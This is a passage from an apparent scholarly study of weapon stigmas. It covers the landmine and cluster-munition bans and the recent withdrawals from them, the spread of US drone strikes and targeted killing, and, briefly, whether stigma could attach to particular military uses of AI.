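Leaders hold back because of the reaction they expect, which may differ from the one they would get. Eisenhower and Dulles believed that world opinion would not tolerate an atomic bomb in Korea, and they had no survey experiments to test that belief. If Schwartz is right that allied publics would be fairly tolerant, part of the restraint of the 1950s rested on a mistake. The British experiment suggests that politicians revise their views when they see the data, so publishing results like his could reduce the disgrace that leaders expect. Polls in which six people in ten oppose autonomous weapons could increase it, at least among politicians who do not ask how the answers change once a rival has the weapons.

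## Landmines and cluster munitions, whose usefulness armies disputed

Campaigners deliberately created the stigma on landmines within a few years in the 1990s, whereas the stigmas on gas and nuclear weapons grew over decades without anyone planning them from start to finish. Almost every army already owned landmines and most said they needed them, so the campaigners had to dispute the weapon's usefulness as well as its morality. Since 2024, several governments that had accepted a ban have decided that they need the banned weapons after all, which is an unusually direct test of what happens to a stigma when demand for a weapon rises.

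### The case against the mine

An anti-personnel mine is a small explosive charge that goes off when anyone, soldier or civilian, steps on it or catches a tripwire, and it can still do so after the war ends. (Anti-tank mines are larger and need the weight of a vehicle.) In the mid-1990s, mines killed or injured an estimated 2,000 people a month, most of them civilians. A mine that cost $3 to buy cost between $200 and $1,000 to clear.

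Human Rights Watch and other groups founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines in 1992. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) called for a total ban in February 1994, and in 1995 it launched a public campaign with a potential audience of more than 700 million people. According to *The Banning of Anti-personnel Landmines*, the ICRC had never run such a campaign before.

Governments answered the moral case against landmines by pointing to their military usefulness. The laws of war permit a good deal of suffering if the military reason is good enough, and most defence ministries thought it was. At a meeting the ICRC held in January 1994, military experts from various countries unanimously called mines a legitimate weapon with no viable alternative and blamed the civilian casualties on irregular forces. Negotiators who met in 1995 and 1996 to revise the 1980 Convention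 on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), whose parties decide by consensus, mostly started from the same belief and would agree only to new restrictions. The ICRC therefore set out to check whether the belief was true.

### The Red Cross study

The ICRC published *Anti-personnel Landmines: Friend or Foe?* in 1996. Patrick Blagden, a retired British brigadier who had been the United Nations' senior adviser on mine clearance, wrote most of it. He reviewed 26 conflicts since 1940, using only open sources. In February 1996, eight officers and former officers from eight countries, including Blagden, met in Geneva. They added cases from their own experience and agreed unanimously on the conclusions.

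They found no conflict in which anti-personnel mines had played a major part in the outcome. At best the mines had marginal tactical value under demanding conditions, and the officers thought the humanitarian consequences far outweighed it. Iraq laid an estimated 9 million mines in and around Kuwait before the 1991 Gulf War. An American division that had expected to need 18 hours to break through the Iraqi positions did it in two. In Rhodesia, infiltrators with shovels took about two hours to cross a border minefield 25 metres wide. The government eventually widened it to two kilometres, but infiltrators still got across.

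Mines also hurt the armies that laid them. In Korea, United Nations soldiers wandered into their own minefields, and patrols were afraid to use the safe lanes. In 1988 South African engineers talked their commanders out of laying a 30-kilometre minefield in Namibia because it would have taken months to lay, cost millions to maintain, and needed constant watching, while an enemy could have driven round it in half an hour.

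One estimate in the study helps to explain how a mine can be both a poor weapon and a humanitarian disaster. With three mines for every metre of front, a person crossing a minefield has about a 10% chance of stepping on one. A soldier who crosses once will probably get through, but a villager who crosses on 30 days, taking a slightly different path each time, has only about a 4% chance (0.9³⁰) of never stepping on a mine.

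By August 1997, 55 active and retired officers from 19 countries had endorsed the study's conclusions. They included Sir Peter de la Billière, who had commanded British forces in the Gulf War, and former chiefs of staff from France, Canada and Croatia. But 12 of the 55 were Peruvian, and none came from the United States, Russia, China, South Korea, Finland, Poland or the Baltic states. In 2004 another group of ten officers, from countries including Ukraine and the United States, reaffirmed the study and went further. According to the ICRC's summary, they held that using anti-personnel mines was not justifiable under any circumstances.

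### What the armies replied

The Congressional Research Service's *Landmines* explains that armies use mines to protect their own troops from an advancing enemy or to steer him into ground where their guns can hit him. Armies do not usually argue that mines win wars. In a 1995 briefing, the US Army claimed that mines had saved American lives in both world wars, Korea and the Gulf. Blagden noticed that the Army had left out Vietnam, where American troops suffered many casualties from their own mines. Australia's defence minister wrote to correct the study's account of Vietnam, saying that Australian engineers had fenced and recorded their minefields scrupulously and cleared them before leaving.

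There are better objections than these. The ICRC had called for a ban two years before it published the study, so it was hardly a neutral sponsor. The study also set too high a standard, because hardly any single weapon decides a war. Armies buy barbed wire without expecting it to win a campaign. A fairer test, and the one used for G in the decision rule, is whether a unit with mines holds its ground better than the same unit with the best substitute. There is less evidence on this question. Blagden reported that the American and British armies had looked for alternatives without finding an obvious one. Barbed wire covered by aimed fire could delay infantry about as well as mines, but took a lot of labour to put up. He was more impressed by a South African border system in which sensors alerted a soldier in an armoured post, who then decided whether to set off a charge.

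A 1994 study for the Pentagon by the Institute for Defense Analyses, which the ICRC cites in support, concluded that anti-personnel mines were much less useful than anti-tank mines. They would be useful enough to rule out arms control only if an attacker got close to the defender's positions, sent his infantry in on foot, and moved that infantry separately from his armoured vehicles. The institute doubted that future wars would be fought this way, but parts of the war in Ukraine were, thirty years later.

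In September 1997 the American government asked for an exception for Korea from the proposed ban on anti-personnel mines. About 37,000 American troops helped to defend Seoul, which was within an hour's drive of the border, and North Korea had an army of about a million men. American planners wanted minefields to slow a massed infantry attack until reinforcements arrived. They also wanted to keep the anti-personnel mines that the United States packed with its anti-tank mines to stop enemy engineers from clearing the anti-tank mines by hand. The other governments refused both requests, and President Bill Clinton declined to sign the treaty.

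The historical evidence for the Korean case is mixed. Chinese infantry often walked through the United Nations' minefields in 1950–53 and accepted the losses, as Iranian volunteers later did against Iraq. But the United States argued that mines would delay an attack, and a minefield may have delayed an enemy who eventually crossed it. American generals disagreed among themselves. Fifteen retired commanders, including Norman Schwarzkopf, who had led the coalition in the Gulf War, published an open letter to Clinton in 1996 supporting a ban. Alfred Gray, a former head of the Marine Corps, knew of no case in Korea, Vietnam or the Gulf in which American mines had driven the enemy into a trap.

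### How the stigma spread

Richard Price's history of the chemical weapons taboo traced a norm that diplomats created partly by accident. His next study, *Reversing the Gun Sights* (1998), examines the norm against landmines, which campaigners set out to create, and argues that they taught governments to see their own security interests differently. Most research on such campaigns had dealt with subjects like human rights or the environment. Weapons are a harder case because governments guard military decisions more closely.

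He describes four techniques that campaigners used. They first made mines an issue by publishing casualty figures that no government had collected. They then built networks of surgeons, deminers, veterans and sympathetic officials. They also attached the new norm to an old one, which he calls *grafting*. Soldiers already accepted that they should not attack civilians indiscriminately or cause needless suffering, and most considered gas unacceptable, so campaigners presented the mine as another weapon of that kind. Finally, they repeatedly demanded that each government justify its position in public, which shifted the burden of proof onto those who wanted to keep the weapon.

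The last technique worked partly because armies had so little evidence that mines were useful. The Red Cross study found no sign that any professional military organisation had systematically researched how anti-personnel mines performed in combat. A minister who had to defend the mine could usually cite only doctrine. The arguments about usefulness and morality therefore reinforced each other, since a weapon is easier to stigmatise when its defenders cannot say what it is for.

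Price's account explains well why the change was so fast and why it happened to mines rather than, for example, mortars, but it does less to rule out a simpler explanation of the timing. The Cold War had just ended, and western European armies no longer expected a Soviet invasion, which their minefields had mainly been meant to stop. Krause (2014), in *Transnational civil society activism and international security politics*, lists money, partners, the chance to reframe the issue and high uncertainty about policy among the conditions for such campaigns to succeed. Armies that had just lost their main enemy were uncertain about a great deal. If the stigma took hold because the threat had gone, we should expect it to weaken when the threat came back.

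### Two treaties without the main producers

In October 1996, after the CCW talks had produced only restrictions, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, surprised many of the diplomats present by inviting governments to return to Ottawa within about a year to sign a complete ban. His plan avoided the consensus rule, which let any one country block an agreement. Governments that wanted a ban wrote the treaty themselves and finished the text in Oslo in September 1997. That December, 122 governments signed it in Ottawa. In Santa Clara University's *Jody Williams Reflects on Working Toward Peace*, Williams, who coordinated the campaign for the ban and shared the 1997 Nobel Peace Prize with the campaign, presented this as proof that small and middle powers could work with civil society.

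The Mine Ban Treaty, or Ottawa Treaty, forbids members to use, make, stockpile or transfer anti-personnel mines in any circumstances. It allows no reservations. Members have four years to destroy their stocks and ten to clear their land, though they can be given more time for clearance. They may leave on six months' notice, but a member that is at war when the notice expires remains bound until the war ends. The treaty does not cover anti-tank mines or charges that a soldier sets off himself.

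The United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and both Koreas, which together held most of the world's landmines, did not join the Mine Ban Treaty. Italy, which had been a major producer and one of the largest exporters, did.

The Convention on Cluster Munitions followed the same model. A cluster munition is a shell, rocket or bomb that opens in the air and scatters bomblets over a wide area. It is useful against troops and vehicles that are spread out, but many bomblets fail to explode and remain on the ground like mines. Israel's heavy use of cluster munitions in Lebanon in 2006 revived the issue. When the CCW's members again failed to agree on a ban, Norway invited willing governments to negotiate separately. They adopted the text in Dublin in May 2008 and signed it in Oslo that December. The United States, Russia, China and Israel again did not take part.

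Britain had used cluster munitions in Kosovo and Iraq and went into the Dublin talks hoping to keep two types, but it gave up both and signed the treaty. This is evidence that stigma can make a government give up weapons it wants to keep, although Britain did not expect to fight a large land war at home and could do without them.

### Did the non-members change?

If the treaties only bound countries that had no use for the weapons, they would have changed very little. Non-members' record on landmines is better than we would then expect, but their record on cluster munitions is more doubtful.

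The Red Cross study estimated that more than 46 countries had produced mines. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026), which presents the findings of the campaign's annual Landmine Monitor, counts 15 countries that make anti-personnel mines or keep the option to, and only five that appear to be producing or developing them: India, Myanmar, Poland, Russia and South Korea. The United States banned exports in 1992, several other large producers announced moratoria, and the legal trade nearly stopped. The Monitor has estimated that non-members' stocks fell from about 160 million mines in 1999 to fewer than 50 million. Members have destroyed another 55 million. Old mines deteriorate, and an army may scrap them for reasons unrelated to stigma, but most armies did not replace them.

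American forces laid more than 100,000 mines in the 1991 Gulf War. Over the next three decades, their only known use of an anti-personnel mine was a single munition in Afghanistan in 2002. The norm against mines may explain this, even though the United States has not joined the Mine Ban Treaty, but so may the mines' limited military use. For most of those years American forces were either advancing quickly or hunting insurgents among civilians, and mines help with neither.

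Casualties have probably fallen since the 1990s, when they were estimated at 2,000 a month. Recorded casualties for all of 2025 totaled 6,929. The earlier figure was a projection and the later one counts only known cases, so comparing them gives little idea of how far casualties fell. They have since risen again, however, and 2025 was the worst year since 2020.

Human Rights Watch's *Cluster Munitions* (2026) reports no confirmed use of the weapons since May 2008 by any of the 124 members of the treaty banning them. In the year to mid-2026, however, Iran, Myanmar, Russia, Thailand and Ukraine, none of them members, all used cluster munitions. In 2008 the Pentagon promised to stop using, by the end of 2018, any cluster munition that left more than 1% of its bomblets unexploded. In 2017 it dropped the deadline because it did not have enough replacements. The stigma was strong enough to make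 the Pentagon look for substitutes, but not to make it give up the weapon before it had enough of them.

### The exits

Lithuania was the first country to leave either treaty. Its parliament voted in July 2024 to quit the cluster munitions convention, and the exit took effect on 6 March 2025. Ministers said that Russia was using these weapons in Ukraine and that Lithuania should not restrict its own defence. They also pointed out that Poland, Latvia, Estonia and Finland had never joined. Dozens of other members expressed regret.

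On 18 March 2025, less than two weeks after that exit became final, the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended leaving the mine treaty too. They said that the threat from Russia and Belarus had grown since their countries joined, and that their troops needed freedom to choose their weapons. Finland announced the same intention on 1 April. The five countries' withdrawals were the first in the treaty's history.

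| Country | Joined | Exit took effect | Plans for new mines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia | 2004 | 27 December 2025 | None announced |
| Latvia | 2005 | 27 December 2025 | Intends to develop or acquire them |
| Lithuania | 2003 | 27 December 2025 | Intends to develop or acquire them |
| Finland | 2012 | 10 January 2026 | 1 million, with production from 2028 |
| Poland | 2012 | 20 February 2026 | Almost 15 million from Polish makers |

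Finland's parliament approved the exit by 157 to 18, and Poland's lower house by 413 to 15. According to The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026), Polish officials have also talked about exporting mines to allies, which would go well beyond defending Poland's own border.

The most pointed objection came from Norway, which borders Russia and stayed in the treaty. Its foreign minister, Espen Barth Eide, said he regretted Finland's decision and warned that a weaker commitment in Europe would make it easier for warring parties elsewhere to use mines again. This is the kind of argument about precedent that T. V. Paul attributes to prudent states. The five states that left evidently gave it less weight than the threat from Russia. All five said they would continue to respect humanitarian law and protect civilians, so they were still justifying themselves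 by the norm as they left the treaty.

### Ukraine's suspension

Ukraine could not leave in the same way, because a member at war remains bound until the war ends. On 18 July 2025 it told the United Nations that it would instead "suspend the operation" of the treaty, citing Russia's extensive use of mines. The treaty has no provision for this. Counter-IED Report noted that Switzerland's government decided in October to object formally. Canada, the UN and legal experts also rejected the suspension, according to *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026), on the world affairs blog Global Rift. A meeting of the members in December concluded that Ukraine was still bound. TASS, the Russian state news agency, highlighted that finding in *Kiev produces, uses prohibited mines in breach of its commitments* (2026), though Russia is outside the treaty and has laid mines in Ukraine on a scale that the Landmine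 Monitor calls the largest for decades.

According to the Monitor, Ukraine has since used, bought and produced anti-personnel mines, including 3D-printed ones dropped by drones. A volunteer group has been mass-producing a type called "Wing" since at least June 2025. Ukraine had never fully complied with the treaty, having failed to destroy more than 3 million old mines by its 2010 deadline. For years it denied making mines. Those denials, like Iraq's about gas in the 1980s, suggest that the government expected some disgrace but not enough to deter it.

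### American transfers and American policy

In July 2023 President Joe Biden agreed to send Ukraine artillery shells filled with bomblets. Ukraine was running out of ordinary shells, and American factories could not yet make enough of them. This shortage raised the military utility of cluster shells. Ukraine promised not to fire them into cities and to record where it used them. Britain, Canada, Spain and New Zealand, all members of the convention banning cluster munitions, said they disagreed with the decision, but none cut its support for Ukraine. Biden risked little disgrace at home because Americans regard cluster munitions much more like ordinary weapons than like gas. In 2026 the United States and Turkey disclosed plans for further transfers.

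Anti-personnel mines followed in November 2024. Lloyd Austin, the defence secretary, said that Russian attacks now began with infantry on foot rather than armoured vehicles, and that Ukraine needed something to slow the infantry down. These conditions were close to those the Institute for Defense Analyses had thought unlikely in 1994. The mines had batteries that run down within weeks, after which the mines should no longer explode, and Ukraine agreed not to lay them where civilians lived. A photograph in Human Rights Watch's *landmines action needed to reinforce ban* (2025) shows campaigners protesting at the treaty's review conference in Cambodia on 26 November. Ukraine was still a full member of the treaty, so accepting the mines broke its obligations.

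The United States has changed its rules on landmines repeatedly. President Barack Obama gave up anti-personnel mines everywhere except Korea in 2014, Donald Trump lifted that limit in 2020, and Biden restored it in 2022. Common Dreams' *Global Landmine Ban Treaty Faces Greatest Threat in Decades as Casualties Surge* (2026) reports that the second Trump administration reversed the limits again in 2025. It also cites evidence from open-source researchers that American aircraft may have scattered anti-vehicle mines in or near populated parts of Iran in March 2026. The Ottawa Treaty does not ban anti-vehicle mines, and the United States is not a party to it.

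The military case for mines barely changed between 2014 and 2022, yet the White House changed US policy on them three times. These changes are consistent with the two parties disagreeing about how much the stigma should count. Neither low military utility nor a settled norm can explain them.

### Did the ban hold?

On one reading, the ban lasted only as long as the threat was low. Seven countries that border Russia and are not its allies had joined the treaty: Norway, Finland, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Ukraine. Five have left, Ukraine says it has suspended the treaty, and only Norway remains in good standing. Those five are the only withdrawals among some 167 members, but most members have no reason to expect a land invasion. Finland and Poland had also joined late, in 2012, after years in which their armies wanted to keep their mines.

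Human Rights Watch offers Lebanon as evidence for the opposite reading. Its *Lebanon Joins Mine Ban Treaty* (2026) notes that the Lebanese government deposited its accession on 1 May 2026, during an armed conflict, after two decades of citing security as the obstacle. That took some political will. But Lebanon says it never produced or exported mines, has suffered for decades from mines laid by others, and faces an enemy whose main strength is in the air. It gave up much less than Finland would have by staying in the treaty. The September 2026 review conference of the cluster munitions treaty is even weaker evidence. It declared the use of these weapons unacceptable, but only 74 of the 124 members attended, according to VietnamPlus' *Vientiane Action Plan on cluster munitions adopted*.

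The better evidence that the norm restrained governments is how slowly and openly they left the mine treaty. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of Ukraine in 2022, yet no government gave notice to leave until June 2025. Those that left had to defend the decision in parliament, wait six months, and hear their allies express regret. They would not have had to do any of this if mines carried no stigma. Still, the consequences were minor. No ally imposed sanctions on the five or withdrew troops from their territory, and the condemnation they faced was mostly in speeches.

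Both readings are partly right, and they fit the same explanation. The stigma on mines was real, but governments weighed it against other things, and for countries next to Russia it mattered less than the gain they came to expect from the weapon. A taboo would have ruled out that kind of weighing. The case is less clear about prudence, because a government worried only about its reputation might also have waited three years and then left the treaty with four others.

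The five governments leaving the treaty expect minefields along their borders to deter or slow a Russian attack, but nobody has tested this. The Red Cross officers would have warned them that a long border minefield is worthless unless troops watch it constantly and cover it with fire. The governments did have newer evidence from Ukraine, where mines of all kinds, covered by artillery and drones, helped to stall the Ukrainian offensive in 2023. But much of that delay came from anti-tank mines, which the five governments could have laid without leaving the treaty.

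Because the treaty required its members to destroy their stockpiles, it also restrained them regardless of anyone's opinion of mines. Finland destroyed about a million mines after it joined. It has decided that it wants a million again, but it will not start making them until 2028.

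## Armed drones and targeted killing

The stigma on landmines weakened over several years, mainly in countries that felt threatened by Russia, whereas an American rule against assassination gave way within days of the attacks of September 2001. People usually link the change in the assassination rule with the armed drone, a missile-carrying aircraft that a crew flies by remote control. But stigma could attach either to the machine or to the practice of killing named individuals far from a battlefield, and each can exist without the other. American commandos killed Osama bin Laden in a helicopter raid in 2011, and a drone that fires on fighters attacking a patrol does the same job as any other attack aircraft.

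In *Killing Norms Softly*, Banka and Quinn (2018) define *targeted killing* as the deliberate killing of an identified person whom officials have chosen in advance, without an independent judicial process. This definition excludes "signature strikes", in which the crew fires at people because they behave like militants, without knowing who they are. Counts of American drone strikes usually include both kinds.

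### The ban on assassination

In the mid-1970s a Senate committee under Frank Church investigated CIA plots to kill foreign leaders. It condemned assassination on practical as well as moral grounds, because killings were hard to carry out and likely to backfire. The committee wanted a law against assassination, but President Gerald Ford issued an executive order instead, in February 1976. Presidents Carter and Reagan reissued the ban, and none of the three orders defined assassination.

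Reagan's government came close to breaking the ban on assassination. In 1984 Oliver North, a White House official, proposed paying Lebanese teams to kill the people behind bomb attacks on American buildings. The CIA's top lawyer thought self-defence would justify the killings, but other senior CIA officials thought they would violate the ban. Reagan approved the plan, then dropped it after one of the prospective teams set off an unauthorised car bomb that killed 80 people. Doubts about whether the killings would succeed also strongly influenced his decision.

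After al-Qaeda bombed two American embassies in 1998, President Clinton authorised the CIA to capture bin Laden and to kill him if he resisted. Two senior CIA officers later said they would have opposed anything that looked like an assassination, and one of them would have refused a direct order to kill him. Their accounts are more believable because this was awkward to admit after September 2001. But the Pentagon was willing to fire missiles at bin Laden when a surveillance drone spotted him in Afghanistan, and he got away because the strike took five hours to prepare. Officials evidently objected more to the CIA killing bin Laden than to his death.

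In July 2001 the United States was still criticising Israel, then the only country with a regular programme of targeted killing. Secretary of State Colin Powell expressed "distress and opposition". Martin Indyk, the ambassador to Israel, called the attacks extrajudicial killings that his government did not support. Washington could easily criticise Israel because it had no such programme of its own to defend.

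### From one strike to hundreds

About a week before the attacks of 11 September 2001, George Tenet, the CIA director, said it would be "a terrible mistake" for his agency to fire weapons from drones. On 15 September he presented a plan to hunt and kill al-Qaeda members anywhere in the world, and briefed the president's team on armed drones. President George W. Bush gave the CIA the authority it wanted, and the agency drew up a list of about two dozen people.

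The first drone strike away from a conventional battlefield came in Yemen on 3 November 2002. It killed Qaed Salim Sinan al-Harethi, a senior al-Qaeda member, and five others. Yemen had agreed to claim responsibility, but Paul Wolfowitz, the US deputy defence secretary, praised the operation on television and caused a diplomatic row. Almost a decade passed before another high-level official spoke on the record about a particular targeted killing.

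The second strike did not come until 2004, in Pakistan. By one count, Bush authorised nine strikes before his final year in office and 36 during it. President Barack Obama authorised more in his first year than Bush had in eight years, and 128 in his second year. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism counted 563 strikes in Pakistan, Somalia and Yemen during Obama's two terms.

Officials refused to confirm that the programme existed but told journalists privately that it was accurate and effective. Banka and Quinn call this mixture *quasi-secrecy*. By the time the government openly admitted to the strikes in 2012, Americans had been reading about them for years, and nobody had ever asked the public to accept a new policy. In a *Washington Post* poll that year, 83% of respondents supported the strikes. Yemen and Pakistan had also demanded the secrecy, so it is not simply evidence of shame.

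### The legal argument

The government kept the ban on assassination but argued that it did not apply. Congress authorised force against those responsible a week after the attacks, so officials could treat al-Qaeda members as enemy combatants rather than criminal suspects. The government argued that killing a combatant in war is not assassination, and that killing someone who is about to attack is self-defence.

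That left the problem of how to justify killing people who were not about to attack anyone. An attack is ordinarily called imminent when it is close at hand. *The Obama Administration's conceptual change* examines how officials relied on the concept of imminence from 2010 to justify drone strikes. Under a Justice Department memorandum, a threat could be "imminent" without clear evidence of a specific attack in the immediate future. Michael Hayden, who had run the CIA under Bush, doubted that any government accepted the American legal case "except for Afghanistan and maybe Israel".

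An anonymous official called the self-defence exemption a fabrication to save face. If so, assassination still carried a stigma, because the government would not otherwise have needed to save face. Obama's attorney general, Eric Holder, likewise objected to calling the strikes assassinations. The word "assassination" kept its stigma, but the practice continued under another name.

### More states acquire armed drones

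The United States had armed drones in 2001, Israel in 2004 and Britain in 2008. *Comparative Public Attitudes about Drone Strikes* (Alparone, Kantorowicz and Klein, 2025) cites a count by Joshua Schwartz and two colleagues in which 15 more countries had acquired them by 2016, bringing the total to 18. More than half of those 15 went on to use them, so at least 11 countries have done so. The total has certainly grown since. A widely repeated figure of more than 100 countries refers to drones of any kind, most of them unarmed. Soldiers now also attach grenades to small commercial drones, so any total depends on what counts as an armed drone.

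Cheaper suppliers made much of the spread of armed drones possible. The Missile Technology Control Regime, an agreement among supplier countries that treated large drones much like cruise missiles, limited American exports. China was not a member and sold armed drones to governments in the Middle East and Africa that could not easily buy American ones. Turkey and Iran became exporters too, and even a NATO member, Poland, ordered 24 Turkish Bayraktar TB2 drones in 2021. The United States had loosened its own reading of the agreement for slower drones in July 2020, partly to win back customers. Fear of setting a precedent had not stopped the first users, and once rivals were selling the weapon, an American refusal to export it would have done little to preserve restraint.

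Germany resisted arming its drones for longer, although it had leased drones from Israel for reconnaissance. Many German politicians associated armed drones with American targeted killing. Norbert Walter-Borjans, a leader of the Social Democrats, objected in 2020 that the line between defending soldiers and "killing with a joystick" was extremely thin. Soldiers replied that they could only watch through their drones' cameras when their comrades came under attack. In April 2022, weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine, parliamentary committees approved missiles for Germany's drones.

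The governing parties had prepared for this in their coalition agreement the previous year, which accepted armed drones for protecting soldiers abroad and rejected extrajudicial killings, including by drone. German politicians had thus dropped their objection to the weapon but, at least on paper, not to the killings. In the United States, by contrast, politicians had little objection to the weapon, and their view of the killings changed after 2001.

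### From militants to a head of state

Israel, Britain and France also carried out targeted killings during these years, still against members of armed groups. In Mali, for example, a French drone strike killed Adnan Abu Walid al-Sahrawi, who led a branch of Islamic State. Keating (2022) argued in *Membership has its Privileges* that governments had tolerated such killings because the victims were outsiders to the society of states. The same governments, he added, had good reason not to accept the killing of one another's officials, and he called this distinction a firewall.

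The United States seriously breached the international norm against assassination in January 2020, when it killed Qassem Soleimani, an Iranian general. On 28 February 2026, the United States and Israel killed Ali Khamenei, Iran's supreme leader. According to Verfassungsblog's *Is the International Norm Against Assassination Dead?* (2026), by Sophie Duroy and Luca Trenta, neither country had directly killed a sitting head of state before. The United States had repeatedly tried to kill Fidel Castro during the Cold War, but always covertly. This time both governments celebrated the killing in public and talked more about Khamenei's record than about law.

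Duroy and Trenta believe that muted reactions made each new step easier. After Soleimani's death, a joint statement by Britain, France and Germany did not mention the killing. Khamenei died in a war, in which a commander may be a lawful target, but whether that justifies his killing depends on whether a state can rely on a war it started unlawfully. Keating's argument concerns what states in general accept, so two governments acting otherwise do not refute it. It would fail if other governments copied them or stopped objecting. Duroy and Trenta say that the norm isn't formally extinct and that many states still denounce assassination when they are the victims.

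### Eroded, reinterpreted or still contested

Scholars agree on most of these events but disagree about what happened to the norm. Banka and Quinn argue that it eroded. In their account, the ban tightly constrained the CIA from 1976 to 2001, after which officials stopped treating targeted killing as forbidden and began treating it as routine. Their best evidence is testimony from insiders such as Robert Grenier, who ran the CIA's counterterrorism work under Bush and acknowledged that acts the agency would once have called assassination had become self-defence.

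Trenta (2021), in *Death by Reinterpretation*, replies that the ban on assassination was already badly weakened by the time of the attacks. Using archives from the Reagan years, he describes how officials around William Casey, then the CIA director, narrowed the ban without openly challenging it. They could say it did not cover terrorists or blur the meaning of "assassination". In his view, the blurring often made it unnecessary to claim an exemption.

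His evidence shows that the arguments used after 2001 were not new. It is less clear that the ban had stopped working. Clinton's officials took great care to define the exact circumstances in which the CIA could kill bin Laden, which would have been pointless if they had thought the ban no longer constrained them. But the CIA had no armed drone in those years, and its other options were unpromising. Some of the restraint that Banka and Quinn attribute to the norm may therefore have come from low military utility.

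A third view is that the rule changed without weakening. Pratt argues in *Norm transformation and the institutionalization of targeted killing in the US* that the prohibitions survived, but their content changed as practitioners changed their conventions, technology and organisations. In effect, officials reclassified the killing of terrorists from assassination to war. His later chapter, *Targeted Killing and Assassination* (2022), also finds no erosion, because the prohibitions still influence how the United States uses force.

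Others doubt that targeted killing ever became fully accepted. *Not completely the new normal* treats bin Laden's death as an opportunity for the United States to promote a norm permitting targeted killing, and describes how Human Rights Watch tried to prevent such a norm. *Bin Laden's targeted killing and emerging norms* (2016) finds that international reactions around the same event varied, with condemnation of earlier killings at one end of the range.

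Part of the disagreement is about words. Banka and Quinn say that the norm lost much of its scope but did not vanish, and Pratt could accept most of that while calling it a change of content. But their descriptions lead to different predictions. If officials had only redrawn a boundary, the new boundary should hold when they next want to cross it. Holder and others still treated killing foreign leaders as forbidden, and the United States has since killed one openly. That favours erosion, at least in Washington, but is weaker evidence about the many governments that have never adopted the practice.

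### What the public objects to

Americans generally prefer drone strikes to sending ground troops, and researchers have usually put this down to *casualty aversion*, the wish to avoid losing one's own soldiers. Alparone and colleagues tested this explanation in 2022 with 5,485 participants in Italy, Poland and Germany. Everyone read that al-Qaeda had bases in Yemen and had tried to bomb an airliner from the participant's own country. One group then read about a plan to attack the bases with paratroopers. The others read one of four versions of a plan for a drone strike. Participants rated the plan from 1 (definitely should not go ahead) to 7 (definitely should).

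| Plan | Average support | Expected risk of own military deaths (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| Paratroopers | 3.77 | 5.07 |
| Drone strike | 4.00 | 3.99 |
| Drone strike, with a reminder that no soldiers would be at risk | 4.06 | 3.46 |

Drones were slightly more popular, mainly because of the Polish participants and one of two Italian samples. In Germany the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. The reminder made people expect fewer military deaths but hardly changed their support. Casualty aversion therefore explains little here, at least beyond the advantage people already assumed drones had.

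Moral and legal information had a small effect, but it was about twice the advantage that drones had over paratroopers. Compared with the version that mentioned only the soldiers' safety, support was 0.27 standard deviations lower in a version which added that drone strikes had often killed civilians. It was 0.23 standard deviations lower in a version where the targets behaved like terrorists but might not be confirmed terrorists.

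Sarah Kreps and Geoffrey Wallace found the same pattern in earlier American experiments. Support fell when people read that strikes might violate humanitarian law, but information about military effectiveness made no difference. This is nearly the reverse of the 2013 experiment on nuclear weapons, in which support rose steeply with effectiveness. The comparison is loose, because the nuclear study gave participants exact odds for two competing weapons.

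Public judgments of drone strikes also depend on who controls them. *The Moral Legitimacy of Drone Strikes*, based on a survey from March 2021, compared tactical strikes, such as those defending troops in a declared war zone, with strategic strikes that kill leaders in places such as Pakistan. It also varied whether a country limited its own strikes or accepted limits from other countries. Respondents saw strikes as more legitimate when outsiders appeared to have more control. They could even excuse a country for civilian deaths if it used drones tactically and accepted limits from other countries. The appearance of outside supervision is therefore valuable to a government worried about disgrace, whether or not the supervision saves any civilians.

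### Did usefulness overcome the stigma?

The order of events counts against the idea that the ban broke down because drones were so useful. Tenet reversed himself in less than two weeks, and the drone did not improve in that time. Special forces and private contractors were also preparing to kill al-Qaeda members, so targeted killing would probably have begun without drones. The attacks had raised the value that American leaders placed on killing these people by any means, which increased G in the decision rule before the technology did.

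Drones' military advantages help explain why strikes rose from one in 2002 to 128 in 2010. Drones could watch a target for hours and fire immediately, without risking a pilot's death or capture. The stigma attached to detention without trial and brutal interrogation may also have contributed. Obama had condemned both, and killing a suspect required neither. Hayden and John Rizzo, a senior CIA lawyer, thought this made killing more attractive to the new administration. They had worked on the Bush policies that Obama was criticising, so they had a motive to compare killing with detention and interrogation.

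The claim that drone strikes were precise supported the moral case for them as well as the military one, since the surveys suggest that people care a good deal about civilian deaths. The research group New America estimated that strikes in Pakistan under Obama killed between 1,934 and 3,094 people, including 129 to 162 civilians. Someone who believes those figures can support the strikes without thinking that usefulness excuses killing civilians on a large scale. But the public got much of its information from officials who leaked favourable stories, and it is often hard to establish whether an unnamed man killed in Waziristan was a civilian.

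Some people inside the CIA still felt the stigma. Elliot Ackerman, a former officer, recalled that his colleagues were troubled less by the killing than by doing on a large scale what they had sworn not to do. Most of them felt they were violating the ban on assassination, whatever the lawyers said. The precision of the strikes and the safety of American pilots had not changed these officers' moral judgement, but they carried out the strikes anyway.

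## Whether stigma can attach to a technology with many uses

German politicians came to accept the armed drone while still rejecting the targeted killings that had damaged its reputation. AI also has uses that can be judged separately, and it has many more of them. It is a *general-purpose technology*, like electricity or computing, with uses across the economy and the armed forces. An army that gave up AI would lose its translation software and spare-parts forecasts as well as any autonomous weapons, so a stigma on the whole technology is hard to imagine. A stigma on one use is more plausible, and governments have attempted something like it with lasers and aircraft.

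### Lasers and aircraft

Armies use lasers to measure distances, guide bombs and train soldiers. A laser can also destroy a tank's optical sensors or blind its crew. Sweden and Switzerland proposed a ban on blinding lasers at a Red Cross conference in 1986, but most governments thought such weapons were science fiction. The ICRC had no victims to photograph, so its 1994 pamphlet compared the new lasers with the gas that had blinded soldiers in 1918. Early the next year, sellers advertised two types of laser that an army could have used to blind people, which made the problem look less distant. The Pentagon dropped its opposition and cancelled its research programme, and the members of the CCW adopted a ban on blinding lasers in October 1995.

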